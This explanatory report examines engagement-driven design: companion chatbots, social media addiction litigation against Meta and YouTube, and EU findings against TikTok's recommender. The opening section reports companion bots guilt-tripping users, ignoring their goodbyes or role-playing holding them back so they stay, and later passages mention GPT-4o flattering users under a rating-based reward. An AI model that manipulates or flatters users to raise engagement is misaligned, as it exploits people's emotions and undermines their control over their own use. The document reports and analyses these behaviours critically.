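*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 working paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and co-workers, examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot replied with a tactic that could keep the user from leaving. Some bots said the user was leaving too soon or hinted at a secret they hadn't yet shared. Others acted hurt, ignored the goodbye, or role-played holding the user back. One of the six, the wellness app Flourish, used none of these tactics.

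The researchers then tested such replies on about 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would quit the app, so a company that counted only messages sent after a goodbye would record the tactics as a success even if they drove customers away.

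This study shows what the apps do but not why. The clingy farewells could come from a reward for longer conversations, from written instructions to play a devoted partner, or from the many clingy lovers in the fiction that language models learn from. Meta's experiment with hearts suggests that the reward can matter, since that chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. Finding the cause for a companion app would require comparing its farewells before and after each stage of training.

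### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed and run their services, harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

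Her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her difficulties, not that social media caused them. They pointed to infinite feeds, autoplay and notifications. According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos she saw. Section 230, a provision of US law, generally protects internet companies from liability for what other people post.

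That legal boundary also limits what we can learn from the verdict about recommendation algorithms. The lawyers had reason to focus on features that engineers had built. The jury did not decide whether a ranking system had learned to exploit KGM, and the reported arguments do not depend on reinforcement learning.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the boundary is illusory. He argues in *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction* (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, 2026) that a feed consists of other people's posts, and that arranging them is an editorial decision. He expects the appeal to depend partly on this. He also worries that redesigning the services would hurt communities that benefit from them and were not represented at the trial.

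Meta argued that KGM's troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. There was some evidence that social media had helped her cope. YouTube argued that it is more like television than social media, and that she had watched its endlessly scrolling short videos for only about a minute a day on average. It is hard to establish what caused her troubles because a trial about one person has no comparison group, so nobody can observe how she would have fared without the apps.

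The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal in early July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). ABC News reported YouTube's appeal the following week (*YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A second Los Angeles trial ended before opening statements when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled in early November.

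Meta also settled with nearly every US state and territory in August 2026, several days into a separate trial in Oakland. The main agreement is worth about $17 billion and includes no admission of wrongdoing. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that about 30 per cent of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and paying a matching sum.

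Most terms of Meta's teen safety settlement concern features that people designed. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Agrees To $17 Billion Settlement Over Teen Safety Lawsuit* lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, an overnight block, muted notifications during school and at night, and hidden like counts. Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised, the only listed term that directly removes the ranking algorithm's influence. The settlement still needed court approval when the parties announced it.

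### The European Commission and TikTok

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names the highly personalised recommender as well as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. It describes constant new videos as putting users on "autopilot", a state that closely resembles the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

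The Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Kuaishou counted an increase in one of these measures, how often people open the app, as the main success of its retention policy.

The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender. It considered TikTok's existing time-management tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

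In July, the Commission reached similar preliminary conclusions about Instagram and Facebook. Eunews (2026) reported that, according to a spokesperson, neither company had offered anything by early September that would let the Commission close the cases.

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued a second set of preliminary findings against TikTok, about what its algorithm recommends. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. The longer text in advertising.gr's *Προειδοποίηση της Κομισιόν προς το TikTok για τις επιπτώσεις του αλγορίθμου του* says that the system treats repeated watching as a sign of interest. Pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives priority to watch time. The Commission proposes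 that TikTok stop using watch time to choose recommendations and rely more on what users explicitly say they want.

This is a direct conflict between a behavioural proxy and a stated preference, and a model that only predicts watch time could produce it without reinforcement learning. The Commission did not say in its announcements whether TikTok uses reinforcement learning.

TikTok told Reuters that the findings were inaccurate and that it gives users direct control over their feeds, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. Both sets of findings are preliminary, and TikTok can inspect the file and reply. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

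### The dispute over "addiction"

Courts and regulators use the word "addictive" more freely than psychiatrists do. Neither main diagnostic manual, the DSM-5 or the World Health Organization's ICD-11, lists social media addiction as a disorder. The ICD-11 does list gaming disorder. That diagnosis requires loss of control over gaming, growing priority over other activities and continued play despite harm, with serious effects on the person's life that normally last at least a year.

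Researchers who use the term "addiction" point out that some heavy users of social media show the same pattern. Critics of the term say that questionnaires adapted from substance addiction can misclassify a strong but ordinary habit as an illness. In a 2025 paper, *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed American Instagram users. About 18 per cent considered themselves at least somewhat addicted, but only 2 per cent reported symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. They also found that encouraging people to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less in control of it.

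Two per cent of a billion users is 20 million people, so the problem matters even at a low rate. People can also be harmed without being clinically addicted, and the self-control problems that Allcott and colleagues studied probably affect many such people. When judging an engagement reward, whether people use the service as they would choose to matters more than whether their use meets a clinical threshold.

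Meta replied that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", but this does not address whether an app encourages use that people regret. An app can do so without causing depression, and teenagers who are already depressed may use an app heavily because of it.

### Built features and learned actions

In most of these cases, a decision that people made and a choice that an algorithm made worked together:

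| Part of the service | What people decided | What the algorithm chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | The feed has no end | Which items fill it |
| Autoplay | The next video starts by itself | Which video comes next |
| Notifications | The app may interrupt people | On some services, who gets one and how many |
| TikTok's "For You" feed | Watching counts as interest | Which videos each person is likely to watch |
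| GPT-4o's replies | Users' ratings count toward the reward | The wording and tone of each reply |

An infinite feed would be hard to leave even if a person had picked every video, so a better ranking target would still leave users in a feed with no stopping point. Banning infinite scroll would not change the ranking's target, and a chatbot can flatter users without any of the features in the Los Angeles case.

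None of the company statements, leaked documents or legal findings described here shows a deployed system that learned to change users' preferences in order to earn more reward. The GPT-4o update comes closest to a learned, unintended action, but OpenAI describes a model that catered to preferences users already had. The Commission alleges that repeated exposure can worsen eating disorders and lower self-esteem, which would be changes in users. It doesn't allege that TikTok's algorithm selected videos because they had those effects.

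Such records could easily miss preference change as a learned strategy, because the evidence for it would consist of training rewards, logs and comparisons between policies, which companies rarely publish. The trials might have made some of this evidence public, but settlements also keep internal documents from becoming public, as The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes. Meta's settlement gives an independent auditor wide access to company information, but the auditor's job is to assess the new safety features, which may not include examining what the ranking system learned.
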